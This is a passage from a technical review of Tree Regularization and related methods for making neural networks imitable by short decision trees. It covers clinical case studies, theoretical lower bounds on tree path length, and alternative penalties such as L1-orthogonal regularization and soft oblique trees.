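If a network uses its memory, it can give different predictions for two patients with the same current measurements. A tree that uses only those measurements must give both patients the same prediction, so it can't match the network on both. If a patient's predicted risk rose while the current measurements stayed the same, a doctor could not find the reason in the tree.

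In the artificial task, the correct answer is "yes" when the first feature is on and the process that generates the data is in the first of five hidden states. With a penalty strength of 1,000, the tree answers "yes" when the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. The published probabilities show that this tree only approximates the true process, although Wu and colleagues say that it recovers it. In the first hidden state, the fourth feature is on only half of the time, so the tree misses half of the "yes" steps. The tree also wrongly answers "yes" when the second state produces the same pattern, which accounts for about 23% of its "yes" answers in the long run.

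Earlier steps would help, because the process stays in the first state with probability 0.7. But the network behind this tree did not use them in its yes-or-no answers, since the tree matches it on all 5,000 steps. The penalty may contribute to this, because a network that does not use earlier steps is easier for such a tree to copy. But the same is true of the tree printed for a penalty strength of 1, so the penalty may not be the main cause.

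The tree is short, with three questions and an average path length of 1.6. But making a tree this simple may reduce accuracy considerably, since the AUC in the 2017 appendix had already dropped by about 0.1 at a path length of 3.4.

### Repeated runs and clinicians' comments

Readers would have little reason to trust a tree if every training run produced a different one. Wu and colleagues trained ten networks on the artificial task from different random starts. Seven gave trees with the same structure, and the other three had extra branches but the same main questions. With a very weak penalty of 0.01, the trees varied widely.

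The main text gives the strength for the ten runs as 7,000, but the appendix gives 1,000. Wu and colleagues say that trees for sepsis were also nearly identical between runs, but they give no count, and they later found repeated runs less consistent. Trees that agree across runs can still be wrong, since all ten can leave out the same thing.

For sepsis, Wu and colleagues showed trees from the 100-unit network at strength 2,000 to a clinical expert. He said they helped him understand what the network might be doing and decide whether to trust it. The ventilation tree used respiratory rate, carbon dioxide, blood oxygen and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which he found sensible because all four relate to breathing. But the share of oxygen in the air is also a ventilator setting, so it could partly reveal that a patient is already on a ventilator.

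The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Wu and colleagues argue that a list of influential measurements would not have allowed such reasoning.

Alternatively, the tree may have misdescribed the network. Predictions of death in hospital have the lowest fidelity in the table, 0.81, so the tree and the network disagree on almost one in five. That figure comes from a 50-unit network, and the paper doesn't give the fidelity of the tree that the expert saw. Running the network on the young patients in question would show whether it makes the same odd predictions. If it does, the tree shows a real problem.

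Clinical collaborators confirmed that two prominent features in the HIV adherence tree, the amount of virus at the start and the number of earlier treatments, were useful predictors. Patients with more virus often need several drugs, which makes it harder to take them all as directed. These comments show that experts can connect a tree with what they know. They are weak evidence for the penalty, because Wu and colleagues report no blind comparison in which clinicians also judged trees from other networks.

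### Does a short path make a readable tree?

Wu and colleagues consider trees with path lengths up to 25 small enough to work through by hand, but they did not measure how long this takes or how often people make mistakes. For sepsis, a reader would have five trees to work through. The networks received standardised measurements, so a threshold of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Someone has to convert such thresholds back into ordinary units before the tree is convenient to use at the bedside.

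User studies give some support to path length as a measure of readability. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues asked people questions about trees of different shapes. Difficulty depended most on how deep in the tree people had to look for the answer. For a single prediction, this depth is the path length, though someone checking the whole tree also has to read the rare long paths.

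A tree may not be the best format either. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared trees, sets of rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the resulting predictions. People using the tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently. A small tree can be rewritten as a table without changing its predictions, so a hospital could give doctors whichever they prefer.

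A path can also contain questions that are irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a tree recommends ventilation if a patient has fast breathing, low oxygen or high carbon dioxide, and checks for them in that order. For a patient with only high carbon dioxide, the answers are "no", "no" and "yes". The last answer alone is enough for the recommendation, but a doctor reading the path might think that normal breathing and oxygen contributed to it.

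Changing the order of the questions doesn't solve this. A patient with none of the three signs needs all three questions, because any sign would change the answer. A patient with only the sign asked about last follows the same path until the final question. With 20 signs, the second patient's path has 20 questions, 19 of them redundant. Izza and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some rules, every possible tree has paths with arbitrarily many redundant questions.

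The remedy is to shorten the explanation after following the path. State and colleagues describe a "sufficient reason" as a minimal set of a patient's feature values that guarantees the tree's prediction, whatever the other values are. To find one, a program can drop the conditions on the path one at a time. A condition is unnecessary if every endpoint that can still be reached without it gives the same prediction. In the ventilation example, this leaves only high carbon dioxide. The average path length includes the unnecessary conditions, so it can overstate how much a doctor needs to read.

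Path length can also understate the complexity of a model. Wu and colleagues built hybrids in which a hidden Markov model sorts the time steps into hidden states and makes a prediction, and a recurrent network corrects it. The penalty and the tree apply only to the network's part. On speech, a hybrid with 50 hidden states reached an AUC of 0.913 with a path length of about 1. But a hidden Markov model with 50 states reached 0.919 alone, and a tree that imitates it has a path length of 63.8. The hybrid's short tree therefore describes a correction that adds little and omits the part that makes most of the prediction. Wu and colleagues say that people can inspect each hidden state, but they did not test whether anyone could understand 50 of them.

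The published HIV results for these hybrids also seem to contain a copying error. At five penalty strengths, the AUC for low CD4 counts matches to four digits the AUC for ventilation in the sepsis table.

### The objection that the tree is not the network's reasoning

In a survey of methods that combine trees with neural networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) agree that fitting a tree to an ordinary network usually gives poor accuracy and fidelity. They see a benefit in preparing the network during training, but object that the penalty reduces accuracy somewhat, because the network can no longer draw whatever boundary fits the data best. They also object that the penalty adds little to interpretability. In their view, a tree fitted afterwards can't explain how the network actually reaches its decisions.

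The sepsis results support the first objection only for strong penalties, since a penalty strength of 70 did not lower either AUC in the table above. The objection about reasoning is correct and would hold even at a fidelity of 1, as it did for the two three-pixel networks that shared a tree.

Li and colleagues also consider a tree fitted after training untrustworthy, because many different networks can be about equally accurate. Tree Regularization relies on this fact. The seven matching trees suggest that the penalty can narrow the choice of networks on a simple artificial task. The evidence is weaker for patient data, and a hospital would have to repeat the training several times on its own data to find out whether the penalty does the same there.

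## Why trees become hard to read when there are many inputs

The networks that Wu and colleagues trained to resemble trees had between 2 and 40 input features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With this many inputs, the tree's paths become long, its questions mean little to a reader, many different trees fit equally well, and the path-length estimator becomes enormous.

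### Relevant inputs and available inputs

Path length depends on how many inputs affect the answer and how they combine, rather than on the total number of inputs. If a network has a million inputs but predicts "yes" exactly when the first one is above 5, a tree can copy it with one question.

A majority vote is a bad case for a tree. Suppose a network has three yes-or-no inputs and predicts "yes" when at least two of them are "yes". A tree can check the first two inputs and then check the third only if they disagree. When the inputs are independent and "yes" is as likely as "no", the first two disagree half of the time, so the average path length is 2.5.

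As the number of inputs grows, stopping early saves a smaller share of the questions. The tree can stop only when one side has more than half of all the votes, and the vote is usually close enough that this happens near the end. With 101 inputs, it takes 94 questions on average.

The network itself can be very simple, since a single unit with equal weights can add up the votes. A long tree therefore shows that testing one input at a time is a poor way to describe the network, not that the network is complicated.

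### The O'Donnell–Servedio inequality

In *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time*, O'Donnell and Servedio proved a lower limit on the average path length of a tree that exactly copies a monotone rule. A rule is monotone if changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The limit assumes that the inputs are independent and that each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

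The influence of an input is the probability that changing it, and nothing else, changes the answer. If I is the sum of all the influences and Δ is the average path length, then

I ≤ √Δ, and therefore Δ ≥ I²

In a majority vote of three inputs, an input matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 1/2. Each input therefore has an influence of 1/2, and the three influences add up to 1.5, so the average path length must be at least 1.5² = 2.25. The actual average is 2.5.

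The proof is short. Count each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, for the inputs as well as for the answer f.

1. For a monotone rule, the influence of an input equals the average of f times that input. I is therefore the average of f times the total of all the votes.
2. At the end of a path, the votes that the tree has not read are still as likely to be +1 as −1. They average zero and drop out, which leaves the average of f × R, where R is the total of the votes the tree has read.
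3. Since f is +1 or −1, this average cannot exceed the average size of R, and the average size of R cannot exceed the square root of the average of R².
4. The average of R² is Δ. Squaring the total gives 1 for each vote read, plus products of different votes, and these products cancel on average because the votes are independent.

In the tree for three votes, R is +2 or −2 half the time and +1 or −1 otherwise. Its average size is 1.5, which equals I. The average of R² is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which equals the average path length. The limit falls short of the true value only because of step 3, since √2.5 is about 1.58 rather than 1.5.

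For a majority vote of many inputs, I is close to 0.80√n, so a tree needs at least about 0.64n questions on average. The true average is higher. The table's last column counts the endpoints of a tree that stops as soon as the result is certain.

| Inputs | Sum of influences | Lower limit on average path length | True average | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 4.79 | 5.81 | 70 |
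| 101 | 8.04 | 64.6 | 94.0 | 4 × 10²⁹ |

Rewriting the tree as a list of rules would not avoid this limit. O'Donnell and Servedio prove that it also applies to any set of rules in which each rule fixes the values of some inputs and exactly one rule applies to each case. For the vote of 101 inputs, such a set needs at least 2^64.6 rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

A second theorem, from *Every decision tree has an influential variable* (O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues, 2005), covers rules that are not monotone. If a rule gives "yes" and "no" equally often, the average path length is at least 1 divided by the largest influence. For three votes, this gives 1/0.5 = 2. Suppose a network gives "yes" and "no" equally often on pictures made of independent bright or dark pixels, and changing any particular pixel changes its answer in at most one picture in 1,000. A tree that copies this network needs at least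 1,000 questions on average. The network's insensitivity to single pixels, which people generally want in image networks, makes the tree long.

Some rules need long trees even though neither theorem shows it. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of inputs are "yes". Changing any input changes the answer, so every influence is 1, and the second theorem shows only that the tree needs at least one question. The first theorem does not apply because the rule is not monotone. But the tree must read all n inputs on every path, because the last unread input can always change the answer. The tree's length depends partly on which questions are allowed. Blais, Tan and Wan (2015) point out in *An inequality for the Fourier spectrum of parity decision trees* that one question would be enough if the tree could test whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd.

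### Approximate copies

A tree doesn't have to copy the network perfectly, so one might hope that a small sample of the inputs would do. Suppose a tree reads a fixed selection of k inputs out of n and predicts whatever the majority of those k favours. For large numbers of inputs, it agrees with the full vote with a probability of

1 − arccos(√(k/n))/π

The total of the k votes and the total of all n votes have a correlation of √(k/n). Both totals are approximately normal, and two such quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. If the tree uses a quarter of the inputs, the correlation is 1/2 and the signs differ with probability 1/3, so the tree agrees with the full vote two thirds of the time, compared with half of the time for a constant answer.

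A tree can do better by varying how many inputs it reads, stopping as soon as the votes it has read make one result likely enough, for example 90% likely. The table compares the two approaches.

| Agreement with the full vote | Share of inputs in a fixed selection | Average share read when stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 75% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 62% |
| 95% | 98% | 73% |
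| 99% | 99.9% | 84% |

For the vote of 101, a tree with 90% fidelity would still need about 63 questions on average, too many to follow by hand.

The training data often stop a tree from growing this large. For example, the minimum leaf size limited the sepsis trees to about 100 endpoints. A tree of similar size, with seven questions on every path and 128 endpoints, would agree with the majority vote of 101 inputs only about 59% of the time. The user would see a short, readable tree with poor fidelity, so short paths alone are not evidence that the tree has avoided the problem.

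The tree penalty can push the network towards a different rule, but it cannot make the correct answer depend on fewer inputs. In their 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in many domains there may be no network that is both accurate and close to a simple tree, because any strong penalty greatly increases the error.

### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are rarely independent, which can make trees much shorter. If 100 pixels form ten patches of ten identical pixels, ten questions are enough to determine all 100 values. The proof above fails for such data because the products in step 4 no longer cancel.

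Weaker correlations help too. Suppose a network adds up 101 normally distributed measurements, each with an average of zero, and answers "yes" when the sum is above zero. If the measurements are independent, one has to know 92 of them to predict the network's answer correctly 90% of the time. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, 27 are enough. A tree would need more questions than this, since each question only reveals whether a measurement is above a threshold.

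The limits for independent inputs therefore show a possible problem, but they don't predict what will happen with photographs or patients. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) provide some evidence from real data in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. They trained networks with four hidden layers on eight public datasets. To explain a single prediction, they used LIME, a common local method that slightly alters the input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The table shows how well two kinds of simple model matched the network, measured by R², where 1 is perfect.

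| Dataset | Features | Decision tree | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Ames house prices | 80 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The number of features is a poor predictor of how well a tree fits. Trees fit worst on wine, which has 13 features, and they fit better on breast cancer, which has 30, than on diabetes, which has 10. On diabetes and Ames house prices, the weighted sum fits much better than the tree, as one would expect if the network mostly adds up many small contributions. However, these are local explanations, and a tree for the whole network could fit better or worse.

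### Questions about pixels and frequencies

A short tree can also be useless because nobody understands its questions. A doctor knows what "Is the temperature above 38 degrees?" means and can check it against experience. But "Is the green value of pixel 20,417 above 0.3?" has no fixed meaning, because that pixel may show a lamp in one photograph and a wall in the next. The penalty counts both questions equally, so it doesn't favor the meaningful one during training.

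Wu and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and left inputs such as pixels to future work. Their speech task had a milder form of the problem. Its 26 features are coefficients that summarise the frequencies in a short stretch of sound, and the rates at which those coefficients change. A split in a tree might depend on whether the fourth coefficient is more than 0.7 standard deviations above its average. The clinicians commented only on the medical trees, so there is no comparable evidence that anyone could understand the speech trees.

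Pixels are also difficult inputs for a tree because the same object can appear in different places. The convolutional unit that finds an isolated bright pixel works anywhere in the row of ten pixels, but a tree cannot reuse a question at another position. If every pixel in the row is dark, the tree must check all eight that have a neighbour on each side, since any unchecked one could be bright. For a black-and-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same task could require 49,284 questions.

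Researchers have nevertheless fitted trees to raw images, mostly to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The digits are centred and similar in size, so they are much easier for a tree to classify than ordinary photographs. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) used a tree eight questions deep. The tree is "soft" because each question gives a probability of going left or right instead of a definite answer.

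| Model | Accuracy on MNIST | Mistakes per 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree trained on the correct answers | 94.45% | 555 |
| Soft tree trained partly on the network's predictions | 96.76% | 324 |
| Convolutional network | 99.21% | 79 |

Learning from the network removed about half of the gap, but the tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. This is partly because only a small fraction of the training data reaches each question near the bottom of the tree.

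These questions are also much more complicated than an ordinary tree's, because each one multiplies all 784 pixels by learned weights and adds up the results. A tree of this depth has 255 questions and about 200,000 weights. A reader can display one question's weights as a picture and perhaps recognise a stroke, but cannot work through a prediction by hand. The accuracy in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well a tree that checks one pixel at a time would do.

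*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) also compared decision trees on MNIST. Trees trained on the output scores of a network with 99.25% accuracy were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, at every depth tested. This is not evidence that people could read the trees, because better accuracy does not give the pixels a meaning.

### Many equally good trees

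When two features are nearly identical, a tree can use either one. Suppose a hospital records heart rate twice, once from an electrocardiogram and once from a finger sensor, and the network's answer depends on whether the heart rate is above 100. If splitting on the first reading matches the network's answer for 990 of 1,000 records and splitting on the second matches it for 989, the tree-fitting program splits on the first. Changing two of those records could make it split on the second instead.

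The number of alternative trees grows quickly. If a tree has ten questions and each feature has one near-duplicate, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the tree that fit about equally well. In a photograph, a pixel has eight neighbours that often have nearly the same value, so a tree with ten questions could have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions.

All these trees may have the same path length and fidelity, so neither the penalty nor the usual checks would distinguish between them. A reader who sees only one tree could wrongly conclude that the feature it leaves out doesn't matter. The trees also stop agreeing when the features are no longer correlated. If the finger sensor slips off, a tree that uses it will give a different answer from one that uses the electrocardiogram, and only one of them can match the network.

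In the 2017 stability test, seven of ten training runs produced the same tree, but the task had only 14 artificial features. We should not expect the same consistency when the inputs are thousands of neighbouring pixels.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested the stability of local trees by drawing new sets of altered inputs and comparing how much importance the resulting trees gave to each feature. On all eight datasets, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.96, where 1 means the same relative importance. This is only partly reassuring, because LIME normally alters each feature separately, which breaks up the correlations that cause the problem. The test also held the network fixed, whereas Tree Regularization produces a new network in every run.

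They also compared the explanation of each input with those of its two nearest neighbours in the dataset. For local trees, the average similarity was 0.51 on handwritten digits and 0.79 to 0.93 on the other seven datasets. Two similar pictures of digits can therefore have explanations that rely on largely different pixels.

### The size of the estimator

Tree Regularization also becomes harder to train as the number of inputs grows, because the path-length estimator takes all of the main network's weights as input. In the parabola task, the main network has two inputs and 100 units in its first layer, so that layer has 200 weights. For a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, the same layer would have about 15 million weights, and connecting these to the estimator's 25 units would take another 376 million. The largest network in the 2017 paper's result tables has 54,700 weights in total.

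For real data, Wu and colleagues typically train the estimator on 100 pairs, each containing one setting of the main network's weights and its path length. A hundred settings can differ in at most 99 independent directions. If the main network has 15 million weights, then for nearly all directions the pairs contain no information about how the path length changes. In those directions, the gradient depends on the estimator's starting weights and penalty instead of on any tree.

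The method might still work. In the parabola task, the estimator also had very few pairs for its size and still worked, possibly because training moves the weights in relatively few directions. But Wu and colleagues describe the method as suitable for recurrent networks with hundreds of units, and their 2017 paper includes no experiment with networks as large as those used for photographs.

Convolutional layers need far fewer weights. The first may have only tens of thousands, whatever the size of the picture, but the whole network is still large. AlexNet has 62 million weights, so an estimator with 25 units would need about 1.6 billion weights of its own.

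Recurrent networks also reuse their weights, so a longer recording doesn't enlarge the estimator, but it can give the tree more inputs. An average speech clip has 614 time steps with 26 features each, so a tree that could use any moment in the clip would have 15,964 inputs instead of 26. Across all the time steps in the training data, the table used to fit the tree would grow from 59 million values to 36 billion, and the program would have to fit a new tree to it after each training step. Using only the current time step avoids this extra computation.

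### A theorem about shallow networks

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, January 2026) studies the reverse problem, how hard it is for a network to imitate a tree. The networks it studies have a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. The layer can have any number of units, and each unit replaces a negative total with zero. The complexity of a function is, roughly, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared weights in a network that produces it.

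With one input, the complexity is the total change in the output's slope. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line over a distance of ε. The slope goes from 0 to 1/ε and back to 0, so the complexity is 2/ε. This is 20 for ε = 0.1 and 2,000 for ε = 0.001. A decision tree jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so ε is zero and the complexity is infinite.

One might try to avoid this by smoothing the jumps. Kumar considers three ways to do so:

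| Version of the tree | Complexity with one feature | Complexity with several features |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp thresholds | Infinite | Infinite |
| Straight ramps at the thresholds | Finite | Generally infinite |
| S-shaped (sigmoid) curves at the thresholds | Finite | Infinite for two or more questions about different features |
| Gaussian blur of the whole tree | Finite | Finite, but the upper bound grows exponentially |

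Ramps and S-shaped curves fail with several features because of the shape of the tree's boundaries. A unit in a single hidden layer changes its slope along a line that crosses the entire input space, but the boundary of a tree's region ends where it meets another boundary, like the side of a rectangle at a corner. To match the tree, a network with one hidden layer would have to cancel the change in slope along the rest of each line, and it cannot do this exactly with any finite sum of squared weights.

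A Gaussian blur replaces each value of the tree with a weighted average of the values around it, which rounds off the corners as well. For d features, a blur of width σ and a region of volume V, the complexity is at most

1.2 × √d × (3.84/σ)^d × V

With σ = 0.1 and a volume of 1, the upper bound on complexity is about 2,500 for two features and 3 × 10¹⁶ for ten. The true complexity may grow more slowly.

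The difficulty largely disappears if only the yes-or-no decision has to match. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 inside a rectangular box and falls gradually outside it. The score doesn't have to drop to 0 at the edge if the network answers "yes" only when the score reaches 1. The network then reproduces the box exactly, and the complexity is finite.

Making the score itself resemble the tree more closely still raises the bound on complexity sharply when there are many features. A number λ sets how steeply the score falls outside the box. If the data are spread evenly around the edge of the box, doubling λ halves the bound on the average difference between the score and the tree. But with d features, it also multiplies the largest term in the bound on complexity by 2^d, which is 4 for two features and 1,024 for ten. The exact match is also easily broken, because a point just outside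 the box has a score only slightly below 1, and a small error in the network would put it on the wrong side.

Tree Regularization rounds the network's probabilities to "yes" or "no" before it fits the tree, so the tree only has to match those answers, which is easier than matching the probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the method must fail with many inputs. It also covers only networks with one hidden layer, whereas the network for the parabola task has three and the medical networks are recurrent. Kumar notes that adding more layers is one way around the limit.

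The theorem implies that a tree can match all of a network's decisions while the network's probabilities look nothing like the tree's sharp steps, so a doctor should not infer from the tree how confident the network is about a patient near a threshold. It also implies that the complexity measure is half of the smallest possible L2 penalty, so an L2 penalty discourages sharp, box-shaped regions. This fits the straight boundaries that strong L2 penalties produced in the parabola task.

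### Deeper networks

Trees also tend to match deeper networks less well. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained networks of increasing depth on several datasets and fitted local explanations to each network. The R² of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the networks had two or three hidden layers. Weighted sums did worse, and their R² often dropped below 0.2 with three or more layers.

Their own method, which uses trees with soft questions, kept a higher R² throughout. They conclude that the thresholds of ordinary trees cannot follow the curved boundaries of deep networks, even near a single input. A tree for the whole network would have to follow all of these boundaries at once, so it would probably fit them at least as poorly.

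However, these networks had no tree penalty during training, so nothing encouraged their boundaries to follow the thresholds of single features. The experiment shows the result of fitting a tree to an ordinary deep network after training, but not how much of the decline a tree penalty could prevent.

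## Ways to shorten the tree or ask better questions

Some remedies for long trees try to reduce the number of questions but keep each one about a single input. Others change the questions so that one question can cover many inputs or be about a concept such as "wing".

### One tree per region

Doctors don't expect one rule to fit every patient, so Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and fit a separate tree to the network's answers in each region. A single network still makes all the predictions, but the training penalty depends on the path lengths of several trees.

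Wu and colleagues penalise only the largest of these average path lengths, because they saw in an artificial example that penalising the sum can oversimplify some regions and leave others with long trees. Suppose the trees for two regions have average path lengths of 2 and 8. Giving everyone in the first region the same prediction lowers the sum by 2, and if the region is small, this loses little accuracy. The second tree, which is the hard one to read, stays as long as before. If only the largest value is penalised, the penalty is 8, and oversimplifying the first region doesn't lower it.

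Penalising one region at a time makes training slow. While the penalty shortens one tree, another grows to improve accuracy. Once that tree is the longest, the penalty moves to it and the first grows again. On public datasets, training took about 900 epochs, nine times as long as with other penalties.

A function called sparsemax solves this by spreading the penalty over the few longest paths. To get each region's weight, it subtracts the same number τ from every path length and sets negative results to zero, choosing τ so that the weights add up to 1. For path lengths of 5, 4.5 and 2, τ is 4.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The more common softmax function would give 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, so even the simplest region would get part of the penalty. When Wu and colleagues tried softmax, some regions again became far too simple. With sparsemax, a region has no weight if its path is at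 least one question shorter than the longest. Training produced nearly the same networks as before in about a tenth of the epochs.

### Tests on rectangles and patients

The first test uses artificial points in two dimensions. Each point's correct label depends on five rectangles, each shifted up or down. Wu and colleagues trained the networks on only 250 points, some with wrong labels, and tested them on 5,000.

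| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length in a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| One global tree | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional, longest path | 0.929 | 8.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 0.931 | 8.2 |

The global penalty gave the shortest paths but lost most of the rule's shape. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the regional penalties are given the five regions in advance.

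Wu and colleagues checked this on four public datasets by giving the global version each example's region number as an extra input. The extra input didn't help, and the regional penalties still scored best at short path lengths. But a clustering program chose these regions, and Wu and colleagues call it essential that regions match categories people understand. The test shows that the networks were accurate and had short trees, but not that a reader would know which tree to use.

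For intensive care, they predicted four treatments, including ventilation and sedation. They grouped patients either by three levels of organ failure or by five care units. Training with the regional penalties produced networks with short paths and high AUCs. The global penalty often left the network almost unchanged, or made it less accurate without shortening the paths much. Fidelity was 0.90 for both intensive care and HIV, no better than many of the single trees from 2017.

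An intensive-care specialist said that the trees matched the categories he already used for patients. He also asked whether oxygen could appear nearer the top of the ventilation tree, and suggested new regions based on organ failure and ventilation together. An HIV specialist compared two trees for a high-risk group, one from the penalised network and one grown directly from the patients' data. He preferred the network's tree because it used more genetic information about the virus. The 2017 paper lacked this kind of comparison, but this one involved only one doctor and two trees.

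The main drawback is that someone has to supply meaningful regions. The reader also has more trees to check, since four treatments in five care units make 20, and the average path length doesn't reflect this. Regions help only if the rule is simpler inside each of them. Dividing the majority vote of 101 inputs by an unrelated feature would produce several trees, each as long as the original.

### Making the estimator more accurate

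Each region needs its own path-length estimator, so errors that were tolerable with one estimator became a serious problem. Wu and colleagues reduced the errors in two ways that also work for a single tree.

Tree Regularization makes its path-length estimator more accurate in two ways. First, it adds training pairs by mixing the main network's saved weights in random proportions that add up to 1, then fitting a tree to each mixture to find its true path length. With 100 to 1,000 mixtures, the estimator's mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.015. Second, it fixes the random seed of the tree-fitting program, which lowered the error from 0.116 to 0.024 in a separate comparison.

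Mixtures lie between the saved settings, so they don't remove the shortage of information in a network with millions of weights.

### A penalty that needs no estimator

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, replace the path length with a formula that has an ordinary gradient:

Ω(W) = λ₁ Σ ‖W‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖₁

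Both sums run over the network's layers. W holds a layer's weights, with one column per unit, I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first sum is the L1 penalty, which pushes most weights towards zero. The second is zero when each unit's weight vector has length 1 and is at right angles to that of every other unit in the layer.

The table shows both parts for a layer with two inputs and two units.

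| Weights of the two units | L1 part | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.8 | 0 |

Only the first pair does well on both. Each unit depends on a single input, so each unit's boundary is axis-aligned, and the two units don't duplicate each other. The penalty still can't guarantee a short tree, because if the next layer adds the two units, the network's boundary can still be diagonal.

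Schaaf and colleagues compared fidelity on the parabola task and seven public datasets. A dash means they couldn't get tree regularization to shorten the paths properly.

| Data | Features | No penalty | Tree penalty | L1-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 0.86 | – | 0.90 |
| Titanic survival | 11 | 0.89 | – | 0.94 |
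| Income | 14 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hospital readmission | 50 | 0.81 | – | 0.92 |

These results include a baseline that the 2017 paper left out, training with no penalty. On the three datasets where tree regularization worked, it raised fidelity by at most 0.02 over that baseline. Training also took 30 to 73 times as long as with the L1-orthogonal version. Schaaf and colleagues appear to have used the original procedure without the added mixtures of weights, which may explain some of the failures.

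On the parabola, only tree regularization combined short paths with high accuracy. On the real data, the L1-orthogonal penalty gave the best balance between path length and accuracy.

The mushroom trees show that a tree can be too short. One tree predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous only from whether it has no smell. Its network has an AUC of 0.88, but the tree reveals almost nothing about the network beyond its use of smell. A second tree, with an average path length of 6.1, shows which features the network combines.

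Stronger penalties also tended to make repeated runs less consistent. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the Titanic data and counted the passengers for whom all ten trees gave the same prediction. With an average path length of 4.7, the trees agreed on every passenger. With a stronger penalty and a path length of 2.4, they agreed on only 70% of passengers, although each tree matched its own network better (0.98 instead of 0.93).

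### Questions that mix several features

An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of features instead of a single feature. It could decide the majority vote of 101 inputs in one step, by testing whether the votes add up to more than 50, and the average path length would fall from 94 to 1. But path length is a poor measure of effort for oblique trees, because one test can contain as many weights as there are inputs.

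Gradient descent doesn't work with definite oblique questions either. A soft tree, like the one for handwritten digits, avoids this by giving each branch a probability:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)/T))

Here w · x + b is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and T is the temperature. If the sum is 0.5, the probability of going right is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) lower the temperature gradually from 1 to 0.01 during training. They then replace each probability with a yes or no, which turns the soft tree into an oblique one.

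They first tried this on artificial data with two features and four classes.

| Model | Questions in the tree | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | at most 15 | 57.1% |
| Oblique tree, conventional training | at most 15 | 59.75% |
| Soft tree at T = 1 | 63 | 90.35% |
| The same soft tree with definite answers | 63 | 83.1% |
| Soft tree cooled to T = 0.01, with definite answers | 63 | 91.8% |
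| Neural network | – | 97.8% |

Cooling the tree during training removed nearly all of the loss from switching to definite answers. But the soft trees had four times as many questions as the ordinary tree, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from mixing features.

Moayyedi and Yang then trained a soft tree to choose yearly maintenance for steel bridges in a simulation. Its inputs are the shares of a girder in four conditions, from best (s₁) to worst (s₄). An L1 penalty pushed most weights towards zero, and pruning reduced a tree with over a thousand questions to just one:

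5.72 s₁ − 0.663 s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0

If this is true, the policy is to repair the bridge, and otherwise to do routine maintenance. For a girder with 60% in the best condition and 30% in the second best, the left side is 3.43 − 0.20 − 3.88 = −0.65, so the bridge needs repair. With 80% and 15%, the left side is +0.60, so routine maintenance is enough.

Over 1,000 simulated bridges, this rule cost 1,594 units on average, only 3.5% more than a neural network's policy. An engineer can check it with a calculator and add other rules, such as requiring major rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girder is in the worst condition. But the problem has only four inputs, all of which are meaningful to an engineer. A weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values would be no easier to understand than the first layer of a network.

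### Searching for the best tree

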